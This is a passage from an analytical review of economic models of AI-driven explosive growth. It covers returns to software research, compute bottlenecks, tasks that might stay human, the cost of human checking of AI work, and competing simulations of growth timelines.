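|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 390 | 400 |
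| 75% | 400 | 1,230 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 400 | 2,700 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 400 | 3,100 | 1,000,000 |

Making AI more efficient moves the lab along a row of the table. If AI can do half the tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises research only from 300 to 390. Further gains can't raise it past 400, because 100 people still have to do the other half.

As the AI becomes able to do more tasks, the lab moves down a column. In the first column, AI that can do 99 percent of tasks is no more useful than AI that can do 75 percent. This is because the lab's humans and machines together do the work of 400 researchers, and giving the AI a new task takes compute away from its old ones.

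An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress, and each has to be fast enough:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = shrinkage of human-only share / ((1 − sigma) × growth of research effort) > 1

For research to explode, the amount of AI labour on the fixed chips and the ceiling in the last column must both more than double each time cumulative research doubles. The slower of the two sets the pace in the long run. In this model, research can explode even though the human share of tasks never reaches zero, as long as automation continues.

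### The estimates

Tadepalli measures the growth of research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The four estimates for efficiency differ widely.

| Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of a fixed score on a science test, open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1/2 |
| Compute for training a language model to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1/6 |
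| Compute for training an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1/6 |
| Old designs retrained, counting only improvements that help at any scale | 1.1 times | 1/6 |

The weighted average is an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year, so efficiency doubles every 9.0 months. Staff doubles every 9.7 months, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

The result depends heavily on the last row, which by itself would put efficiency returns at about 0.1. Leaving it out and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates would put them at about 1.24. The row comes from researchers who found that most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from improvements that help mainly in larger training runs. It may be the most relevant row for an explosion on fixed chips, since companies couldn't count on ever larger runs to get the full benefit of new ideas.

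Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs.

To estimate how much more research AI could automate as its time horizon grows, we need to know how research work divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli estimates this by fitting a curve to 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. On that curve, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. With sigma at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

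The capability result holds even at quite pessimistic values of sigma. It would still be about 1.9 at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, and about 1.35 if tasks were perfect complements. The curve is the weaker part of the argument. Only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. The tasks also had automatic scoring and clear instructions, unlike choosing a research direction. If length isn't what makes research hard, a longer horizon would be weak evidence of how much of it AI can do.

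To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49 percent is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose, not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws. Knowing its rate of progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. No explosions occur in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but they occur in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

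The model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments use. Tadepalli also gives a measure of research effort that includes experiments. It grows faster than staff, so dividing by it would lower efficiency returns to about 0.8.

### Estimates that start from full automation

Earlier work left out the transition and focused on what would happen once AI did all AI research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare how fast software has improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers has grown. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. Their range for r is 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limited compute.

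Much of the data comes from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and the research behind it. Estimates of r from that work include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) and 1.4 for computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the computer vision estimate and adjust it step by step.

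| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training, such as better prompts and tools | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate starts from data, but most of the adjustments to it are judgements. The second row doubles the estimate by converting greater capability into an equivalent number of extra AI researchers, the kind of conversion Tadepalli distrusts. Without this step, the final estimate would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

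Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure research effort by the number of people publishing in a field. They get central estimates of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, but call the data weak and want experiments to replace them. Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 17 months. But they set lambda at 1.40, which assumes that researchers working in parallel make each other more productive instead of duplicating work. With lambda at 1 and r unchanged, the same arithmetic gives about 23 months.

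All these estimates come from years in which compute grew enormously. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips stayed constant. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after training, which could make them too low.

### How much would r matter at first?

Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They judge that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They base this judgment on small surveys of AI researchers and a simple model of research.

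The initial eightfold jump in pace matters more than r. They assume software now doubles every three months, so eight times that pace means a doubling every 11 days. With r at 1.2 and their other median values, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Continuing at the initial pace for a year would produce as much software progress as eight years at the current pace. If r were fixed at 0.8 instead, progress would slow from the first day, but the year would still produce almost five years' worth.

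Overall, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. These are years of combined software and hardware progress, with half of recent progress attributed to software. The estimates also depend on how much software can improve before reaching its limits, which they put at between a million times and ten million billion times.

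Those limits also matter for Tadepalli's result. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually speeds up progress by only 5 percent. Progress would be ten times faster after about 47 doublings, when AI would be around a million billion times as efficient. This growth would count as an explosion under the definition, but software might reach its limits before anyone noticed the acceleration.

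*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, analyses the mathematics of the loop but does not measure r. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date. Which of these happens depends on the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Suppose each new AI takes three months to build, and successive generations improve on the last by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year AI is 1,024 times better and the pace is still rising, but AI's level remains finite at every future date. It could reach infinity only if the generations got shorter and shorter.

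Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can shorten the loop by improving an AI system after training, or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows by how much. Ord observes that models in which better software only adds more AI workers describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He treats these models as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

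### The other two loops

Chips are fixed in these models, but AI could improve chips too. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare three loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* Each figure below is a rough judgement of the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation if laws and other human decisions didn't hold it back.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance by itself | Chance with the loops above it |
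|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 4, perhaps less | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimate for chip technology starts with an r of about 5, then adjusts for the contribution of equipment, the extra capability that better chips allow, and approaching physical limits. In chip production, machines build machines, so r starts at about 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises it unless raw materials run short.

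The loop with the best odds is therefore also the slowest to start, since it needs robots and factories. Software could start first but has the worst odds of the three. The 50 percent estimate already accounts for limited compute for experiments, though critics think this limit would be much tighter.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers in AI often can't tell whether an idea works until they test it, which takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates this experimental compute from the compute used to run AI researchers and to train their successors. If the stock of chips is fixed, more compute for one use leaves less for the others. A company that used all its chips to run millions of AI researchers would have none left to test their ideas.

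Critics at Epoch AI turned this into an economic argument, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs and answers. Let sigma now measure how easily thinking replaces compute in AI research. If it is below 1, there is a top speed that no amount of thinking can exceed. When both inputs have equal weight, the formula is the one that earlier gave the cap on output with half of all tasks free:

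top speed / today's speed = 2^(sigma / (1 − sigma))

| sigma | Top speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

The critics pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make progress only about five or six times faster. Progress would then slow again because ideas get harder to find.

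Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists' estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Researchers can use extra thought to design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and run smaller ones, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. There are also several routes to better AI, and an explosion needs only one of them to avoid the bottleneck.

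Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a model takes half as much compute to train, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But this doesn't help if only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, since companies would use the better algorithms to train better models rather than shrink those runs.

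Forethought replies that for ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments that anyone could run has fallen, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't strictly necessary, but weaker evidence that a shortage of them doesn't slow progress, because the number of researchers and small experiments grew throughout.

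The piece considers a sigma between 0.83 and 1 most likely, and argues that the difference within that range hardly matters early in an explosion. But by its own formula, a thousandfold increase in thinking would make progress 32 times faster with sigma at 1 and only 10 times faster at 0.83. The piece estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of five years' worth of progress within a year on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden's simulation sets this sigma at exactly 1, so it doesn't have the ceiling that a lower sigma would impose.

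### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure sigma directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

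The answer depends on what counts as the input. If it is raw compute, the estimated sigma is 2.58, so thinking easily replaces compute. If it is the number of experiments at the scale of the company's largest models, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a sigma of zero would make thinking and experiments strict complements.

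Both results come from the same history. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest models grow to need a hundred times as much compute. Companies use far more of the cheaper compute per person, which looks like substitution. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, and companies that keep paying for it behave as if they can't do without it.

If sigma is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for a software explosion. If sigma is below 1, an explosion can happen with a fixed supply of chips only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But in that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

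Neither estimate is reliable. They had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. It also puts nearly the same data on both sides of the second calculation, which probably explains much of its very close fit. The first result also depends on how they calculate compute prices. A different method lowers sigma from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1.

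In a later comment, Whitfill adds that sigma might fall during an explosion, which would then run for a while before fizzling out. Evidence on whether small experiments predict what works in large models could settle the matter. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, though other small experiments may reveal little about the largest systems. Companies could test this directly by giving some research teams much less compute than others.

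### From better AI to a faster-growing economy

Even a successful software explosion would at first produce only better AI. The economy would grow faster only if that AI then sped up other research, and then production.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives thinking a weight of about 70 percent in research effort in general, and physical work and equipment the other 30 percent. If thinking increased a thousandfold while physical work and equipment stayed the same, research effort would rise about 126-fold. At the economy-wide r of 0.32, multiplying cumulative research by 126 would raise technology almost fivefold, which is an enormous but finite gain.

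The calculation assumes that sigma between thinking and laboratory work is 1. If it were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold. Chan and colleagues warn that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators need to approve the results.

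Production would still be limited by physical work. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by a fifth to a half if nothing else changed. For growth to explode, the new AI would have to design robots that could do the physical work, and today's factories and workers would have to build the first large generation of them.

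## Could some essential tasks stay human?

The models of full automation assume that machines can eventually do every task. If even one essential task always needed a person, any boom would eventually end.

The fact that people still do a task doesn't show that the task needs them. They may keep doing it because machines cost too much, because someone has to check the machines, because buyers or lawmakers insist on a person, or because no robot can do it yet. Some of these reasons are likely to last much longer than others.

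### The cost of the last few percent

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues argue that firms often do best to automate part of a task and stop there. They study tasks in which someone looks at a thing and classifies it, such as checking bags on an X-ray screen. A firm chooses how accurate an AI system to buy, and pays workers to do the rest:

total cost = wages for the remaining work + cost of AI at the chosen accuracy

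One way to measure the labour that AI saves is by the uncertainty it removes. Suppose a biologist must identify which of 512 species an animal belongs to. This takes nine yes-or-no questions if each answer halves the list. If an AI system cuts the list to eight species, only three questions remain, so the AI has saved two thirds of the work.

Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups, varying the amount of data, the model size and the number of categories, to find the cost of accuracy. According to the curve they fitted, a small system would save 80 percent of the labour in a yes-or-no decision, and one with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation would save 91 percent. With 500 categories, the same upgrade would raise the saving from 35 to 75 percent.

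They then applied the curve to 420 visual tasks in American jobs. AI has to match the error rates of human workers, which came from a survey of 3,778 people who knew the jobs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated how many decisions and categories each task involves, and researchers checked its answers. The table divides up the pay for the visual work that AI could technically do.

| Who shares an AI system | Saved by full automation | Saved by partial automation | Still paid to people |
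|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, each firm builds its own | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome even in the long run. That fits the case where each firm builds its own system, but with a shared system, full automation takes over almost everything. They treat sharing across the whole economy as an upper bound. Even when only firms in the same narrow industry share a system, though, AI saves 96.7 percent of this pay. (All of these figures are for visual work, and the savings come to less than 4 percent of total American pay.)

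Some tasks are harder to automate than others. If firms within an industry share AI systems, AI takes over nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, who sort things into only a few categories, but less than half the visual work of zoologists, who have to tell apart about 250 categories.

The results assume that computing prices stay fixed. But when a thousand firms split the cost of development, each pays a thousandth of it, which affects their decisions in the same way as a fall in price. The shared case is therefore a rough guide to what happens when AI gets cheaper to develop. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites estimates that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. At those rates, the hundredfold larger training run would cost as much in about four years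 as the small one does now. Engineers and labelled data won't get cheaper that fast. Still, Li and colleagues note that very large models would easily reach full automation on tasks of reasonable complexity, so near-perfect accuracy is achievable, though expensive.

Even if AI stopped getting cheaper, its cost could delay full automation for a long time but wouldn't create a permanent weak link. In Li and colleagues' model, a person keeps part of a task only because hiring them costs less than making the AI more accurate. If that work began to hold back the whole economy, its wage would rise until firms paid for more accurate AI instead, much as in Hanson's account of rising wages. The model leaves out this effect because it takes wages as given.

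### Does a person have to check the work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call human checking the ultimate weak link. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can multiply as fast as companies buy chips. The time that people have for checking the agents' work doesn't grow with them. In the model,

cost of checking = wage × time until mistakes show / experience of the checker

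It may take seconds to discover a programming mistake but years to discover a bad investment, and somebody is liable in the meantime. A firm can safely hand over a task if AI does it for less than a person would and checking the work costs less than the firm is willing to pay. If checking costs more than that, the firm may use AI anyway, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the damage. In the model, this unchecked work is a drain on the economy.

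Checking could also get more expensive. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, which AI is now taking over. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employing fewer beginners today would leave fewer experienced checkers in twenty years.

This is a good explanation of why companies hesitate to hand over important work, but the model doesn't really support the claim about an ultimate weak link. It combines human judgement with checked machine work at a sigma of 1, so neither can cap output. If both have equal weight, each hundredfold increase in checked machine work raises effective labour tenfold. Growth stalls only if the share of machine work that people can check falls toward zero. In the core model this can happen when people stop gaining experience, but a steady amount of practice,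 for instance in simulations, prevents it.

The checker also may not have to be human. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program must pass a test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as machine work. They leave to humans only the checks that machines can't yet do, and they expect machines to keep taking over more of these. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, regardless of how an AI found it, although people may still want to make sure that the theorem is the one they had in mind.

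Catalini and colleagues warn more generally against using AI to check AI, because the two may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI gets 1 job in 100 wrong, and a second AI misses 1 mistake in 100. If the misses are unrelated to the mistakes, only 1 job in 10,000 has a mistake that neither catches. If the second AI shares half of the first one's blind spots, about 1 in 200 does. The size of the danger depends on this overlap, and the paper assumes a large penalty without measuring it. Companies can reduce the overlap by using different models or by testing results in the real world. Human checkers fail too. The paper's own examples of failed checking include thalidomide and the complex debt securities behind the 2008 crash.

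People also don't need to check every job. A random sample of 1,000 measures the error rate about as accurately whether AI has done a hundred thousand jobs or a billion. Sampling works badly for rare disasters, since a fault that occurs once in a million jobs has only a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in the sample. Human checking is therefore most likely to remain a bottleneck where mistakes are rare, very harmful and slow to appear, as with some side effects of drugs. But much of the delay there comes from waiting for the results, and a machine would have to wait just as long.

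### Services that people want from people

Computers play chess better than any person, yet the best human players still earn a living from tournaments, because spectators want to watch people. Trammell and Korinek mention other work that might stay human for similar reasons, including childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. They also include human oversight of AI, because people may want the final say on values.

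Production doesn't need most of this work. If every footballer and priest stopped working tomorrow, the mines, power stations and chip factories would carry on. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) makes a similar distinction between bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. In Restrepo's model, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Growth then follows the expansion of computing power, and the labour share falls toward zero. Oversight is harder to class as supplementary, because if people insist on approving each new factory or chip design, their approval becomes a step in production.

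Consumers' preference for services performed by people can still limit how much better off they become. *Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates how much output could rise if machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else and displaced workers move into these services. In this estimate, sigma measures how readily consumers accept more machine-made goods in place of human services.

| Share of tasks that buyers want from people | sigma 0.83 | sigma 0.71 | sigma 0.33 |
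|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million times | 36,000 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 1 million times | 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 4,100 times | 128 times | 8 times |

The review considers a share of 5 to 10 percent and a sigma of 0.7 realistic, but it has no data on what people would want in such an economy. The table's figures in the millions mean only that tastes would set no practical limit. At the low end, an eightfold gain would still mean growth of 30 percent a year if it arrived within eight years.

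The share might also change as people get richer. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, asks whether human work could be a luxury, which in economics means something that takes up a growing part of people's budgets as their incomes rise. If human services are luxuries, they would become more important than today's spending on them suggests.

### Machines that multiply while consumption stalls

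In *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Mookherjee and Ray (2022) list conditions that together are enough for growth to continue while the labour share declines. One is that robot services can produce more robot services. Another, roughly, is that people don't keep shifting their spending toward human work as they get richer.

The first condition can hold without the second. In Trammell and Korinek's example, robots build more robots while consumer services still need people, so the number of machines can grow much faster than consumption. Suppose consumers initially spend 90 percent of their money on machine-made goods and 10 percent on human services, with sigma at 0.5. The supply of human services stays fixed, and the supply of machine-made goods grows by 30 percent a year.

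| Year | Machine-made goods | Total consumption | Spending on human services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 14 | 6.1 | 61% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 95% |
| 30 | 2,600 | 10.0 | over 99% |

Consumption grows by about 20 percent a year in the first decade and by less than half a percent a year in the third. The machine sector never slows down. By the end, it makes thousands of times as much as at the start, but its products are so cheap that consumers spend almost nothing on them. Nearly all consumer spending goes to people who provide human services.

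Physical things could still grow explosively even if human preferences held back measured output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives energy use, chip production and military strength as examples. Consumers' preference for human nannies would not make an army of robots weaker.

But if the machines were used only to make goods for consumers who already had plenty, the goods would keep falling in price and building more machines would become a poor investment. The machine sector would keep multiplying only if its owners wanted something else from it, such as weapons, scientific projects or power over other people. Competing governments have wanted such things before.

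The effect of the last human task depends on where it is in the economy. If only people can do some task in childcare, that may hold back consumption, but it can't stop machines from building more machines. Only an essential human task in making machines, such as one in mining, manufacturing or construction, could do that.

### Rules that require a person

Laws can require a human step in any task, including the production of machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives the example of a ban on using AI without adequate human supervision in courtrooms or hospitals, which would create an artificial bottleneck. How much such a rule slows work would depend on its wording. One doctor might approve a thousand prescriptions a day if the rule requires only a signature, but could see at most 48 patients in an eight-hour day if it requires ten minutes with each.

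The review argues that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because restrictions would have to last for decades across much of the world, while the reward for dropping them could be enormous. It cites England's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got them out anyway, and England eventually gave up. This shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but England wasn't trying to stop its own factories from using the machines. Nuclear energy is a closer parallel, because governments restricted its use at home. According to the review, AI is likely to be more like nuclear weapons, which countries sought despite agreements to limit them, because AI promises both wealth and military advantage.

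Whether the law will reserve some tasks for humans is a political judgement that economic models can't settle. Unlike most other possible limits, a legal requirement to use human workers could last however capable machines became. But lawmakers could repeal it, and the more it held back growth, the more pressure they would face to do so.

### Work that needs hands

If machines did all cognitive work, physical work would still be a weak link. It includes much of the work of making machines, in mines, in factories and on building sites. Until robots can do that work, they can't multiply without human help, so Mookherjee and Ray's condition on self-replication isn't met.

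In late 2026, robots weld car bodies, move goods around warehouses and drive taxis. General-purpose robots also exist, but none can yet take over the whole job of a plumber or a nurse. There is no obvious reason for this limit to be permanent. Human bodies do such work with modest amounts of energy and ordinary materials, so it is physically possible to build a machine that does it.

Robots able to do every job might still not bring explosive growth if they were too expensive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* includes a simple model without technical progress, in which an economy that saves 20 percent of its output grows by 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs about $15,000. The review estimates that the computing for an AI as efficient as a human brain would cost about that much. But it puts the price of an industrial robot, such as a spot welder, at around $100,000. If every AI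 worker needed a body at that price, growth in the model would drop to about 7 percent a year, not counting wear. That figure is too pessimistic, since many AI workers would need no body and mass production should make robots cheaper.

The review rates the slow automation of physical work as one of the more convincing objections to explosive growth, but concludes that the objection is probably wrong. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold, growth would average about 12 percent a year if the increase took 80 years, and 30 percent if it took 35. The review puts the longest plausible transition at 30 to 40 years, based mainly on estimates of how much computing AI would need, which are a poor guide to how quickly factories could build billions of robots.

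## How fast would growth change, and would the data show it coming?

Simulations of automation disagree by decades about when explosive growth would happen. Output becomes infinite within about six years in one simulation, while growth has barely changed by 2075 in another. Most of the gap comes from a few assumptions, and growth statistics are a poor guide to which of them are right.

### A slow future and a fast one from the same model

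Jones and Tonetti run their model forward from 2020 under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they did in American private business after 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. In both, people improve by 0.5 percent a year and, as before, automation and research speed each other up.

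With the historical numbers, the loop raises growth slowly, from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent, which works out to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year.

For the first 75 years, growth is practically the same under all three of Jones and Tonetti's assumptions about the last human tasks, just as the two medical economies looked identical at first. After that, growth explodes if machines can eventually do everything, but falls to about the rate at which people improve if 3 percent of tasks always stay human.

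The computer-industry numbers give a date in a different century. The table shows the March 2026 figures and the revised ones Jones presented in May.

| Machines improve at the computer industry's pace | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, 2020 (% a year) | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Growth in 2030 (% a year) | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Growth in 2040 (% a year) | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Income in 2050 compared with the old trend | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

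In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The revision barely changed the slow simulation but tripled the fast simulation's figure for income in 2050. Small changes in the inputs matter much more once growth starts to cause further growth.

A shortcut gives a rough date for the explosion:

years until infinite output = 1 / ((Phi − 1) × starting growth)

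Phi is the measure of increasing returns from the section on partial automation. With Phi at 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2 percent, the shortcut gives about 22 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the difference to the time it takes to automate the weak links. If growth started at 2 percent, the shortcut would give 47 years.

### Simulations with earlier dates

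Davidson, Halperin and colleagues start from the moment when AI takes over a given share of today's human tasks. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, their economy reaches a singularity in about six years. With 15 percent of tasks in every sector it takes about 16 years, and with 20 percent about 9. (One sentence of their paper swaps the last two numbers, but the caption to its chart has them this way round.)

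*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), a technical note for a calculator about how poor countries would fare if AI reached them late, gives a gentler version. In its scenarios, automation in the leading economies starts slowly, speeds up, then slows again over 15 years. Growth climbs from 2 to 18 percent a year if machines end up doing everything, to 12.1 percent if they take over three quarters of the tasks that people do at the start, and to 7.7 percent if they take over half.

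The 18 percent comes from earlier work by Korinek and Suh, and it follows from the saving formula used earlier for an economy run by machines. They assume that a machine produces half its own value each year, that 10 percent of machines wear out, that impatience is 4 percent and that eta is 2. Growth is then (50 − 10 − 4)/2, or 18 percent. Latham-Proença treats the 15 years as a rough estimate, reasoning that software-heavy industries could change within a few years, while power stations, factories and regulations would take about another decade. The calculator shows results for 5 to 30 years.

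### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) looks only as far as 2030. Charles Jones is an author of this paper too, and the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. In its model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). The user chooses how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms adopt it, how much it improves each task, and how often it replaces people instead of helping them. The model calculates growth, wages and unemployment from these choices.

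| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Other effects by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment up by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment down by about 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | GDP growth of 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, while other workers earn 34 percent more because their work has become the scarce part of production.

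Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. When they fed the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. The survey shows what the public expects, but it is hardly evidence about what AI will do.

Even the extreme scenario excludes robots, and a shortage of physical work limits its research sector, so faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. The model can't produce a singularity. Nearly all of the 15 percent growth comes from using AI in office work, and very little comes from the research feedback loops usually associated with explosive growth.

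### Why the dates differ so much

| Simulation | Sigma across tasks | Speed of automation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 0.3 | 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 15% by 2030 |
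| Latham-Proença | 1 | All tasks within 15 years | 18% after 15 years |
| Davidson and colleagues | 1 | 15 to 20% of human tasks at the outset | Infinite after 9 to 16 years |

Sigma gets most of the attention in this debate, but the speed of automation explains more of the gap among the models that have weak links. As long as capital's share of income is steady, automation in Jones and Tonetti's model adds

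growth from automation = share of remaining human tasks automated each year / (1 − sigma)

to the growth of output per worker. At 1.7 percent a year and a sigma of 0.3, this is 2.4 points. Raising sigma to 0.5 brings it to 3.4 points. Raising the speed to 4 percent, with sigma still at 0.3, brings it to 5.7 points.

In the extreme scenario, AI takes over nearly half of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. That means automating something like 15 percent of the remaining cognitive work each year, about nine times the historical rate for all tasks. Varying sigma between 0.3 and 0.5 makes far less difference. The speed of automation also explains why one of Jones's papers gives 2.5 percent growth in 2075 and another gives 15 percent in 2030. The first calculates that speed from seventy years of history, while the second lets the reader choose it.

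When sigma is 1, the formula divides by zero. Tasks then have no weak links to slow growth, which is why the last two simulations don't need automation to keep accelerating. Latham-Proença calls the tasks complements because no amount of one makes up for leaving out another entirely, but at a sigma of 1 unlimited machine work would still produce unlimited output.

The remaining difference is the starting shock. Davidson and colleagues start their timeline only when AI already does 15 or 20 percent of human tasks. At the historical pace, machines would take almost ten years to reach 15 percent. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation also starts with a shock, with growth jumping from 2 to 4.2 percent in the first year.

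### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey wrote his criticisms on 11 March 2026, when the published forecast put output only 4 percent above trend in 2040. The version with the computer-industry numbers came out later that month and addresses some of his criticisms.

One of Coey's complaints is that the model is based on more than forty years of data and doesn't account for what the last three to five years have shown about AI. The fast simulation partly answers this by letting machines depart from the economy's past pattern. But it bases their new pace on computers and keeps the returns to research at one third. Coey thinks AI could also change those returns by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The paper doesn't address this, and there is little data with which to do so.

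He also objects that a new idea in the model improves machines at every task, whereas real companies direct their research at whatever is holding them back. This is true, but companies had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate of automation already includes the gains from targeting bottlenecks. The objection matters only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to target.

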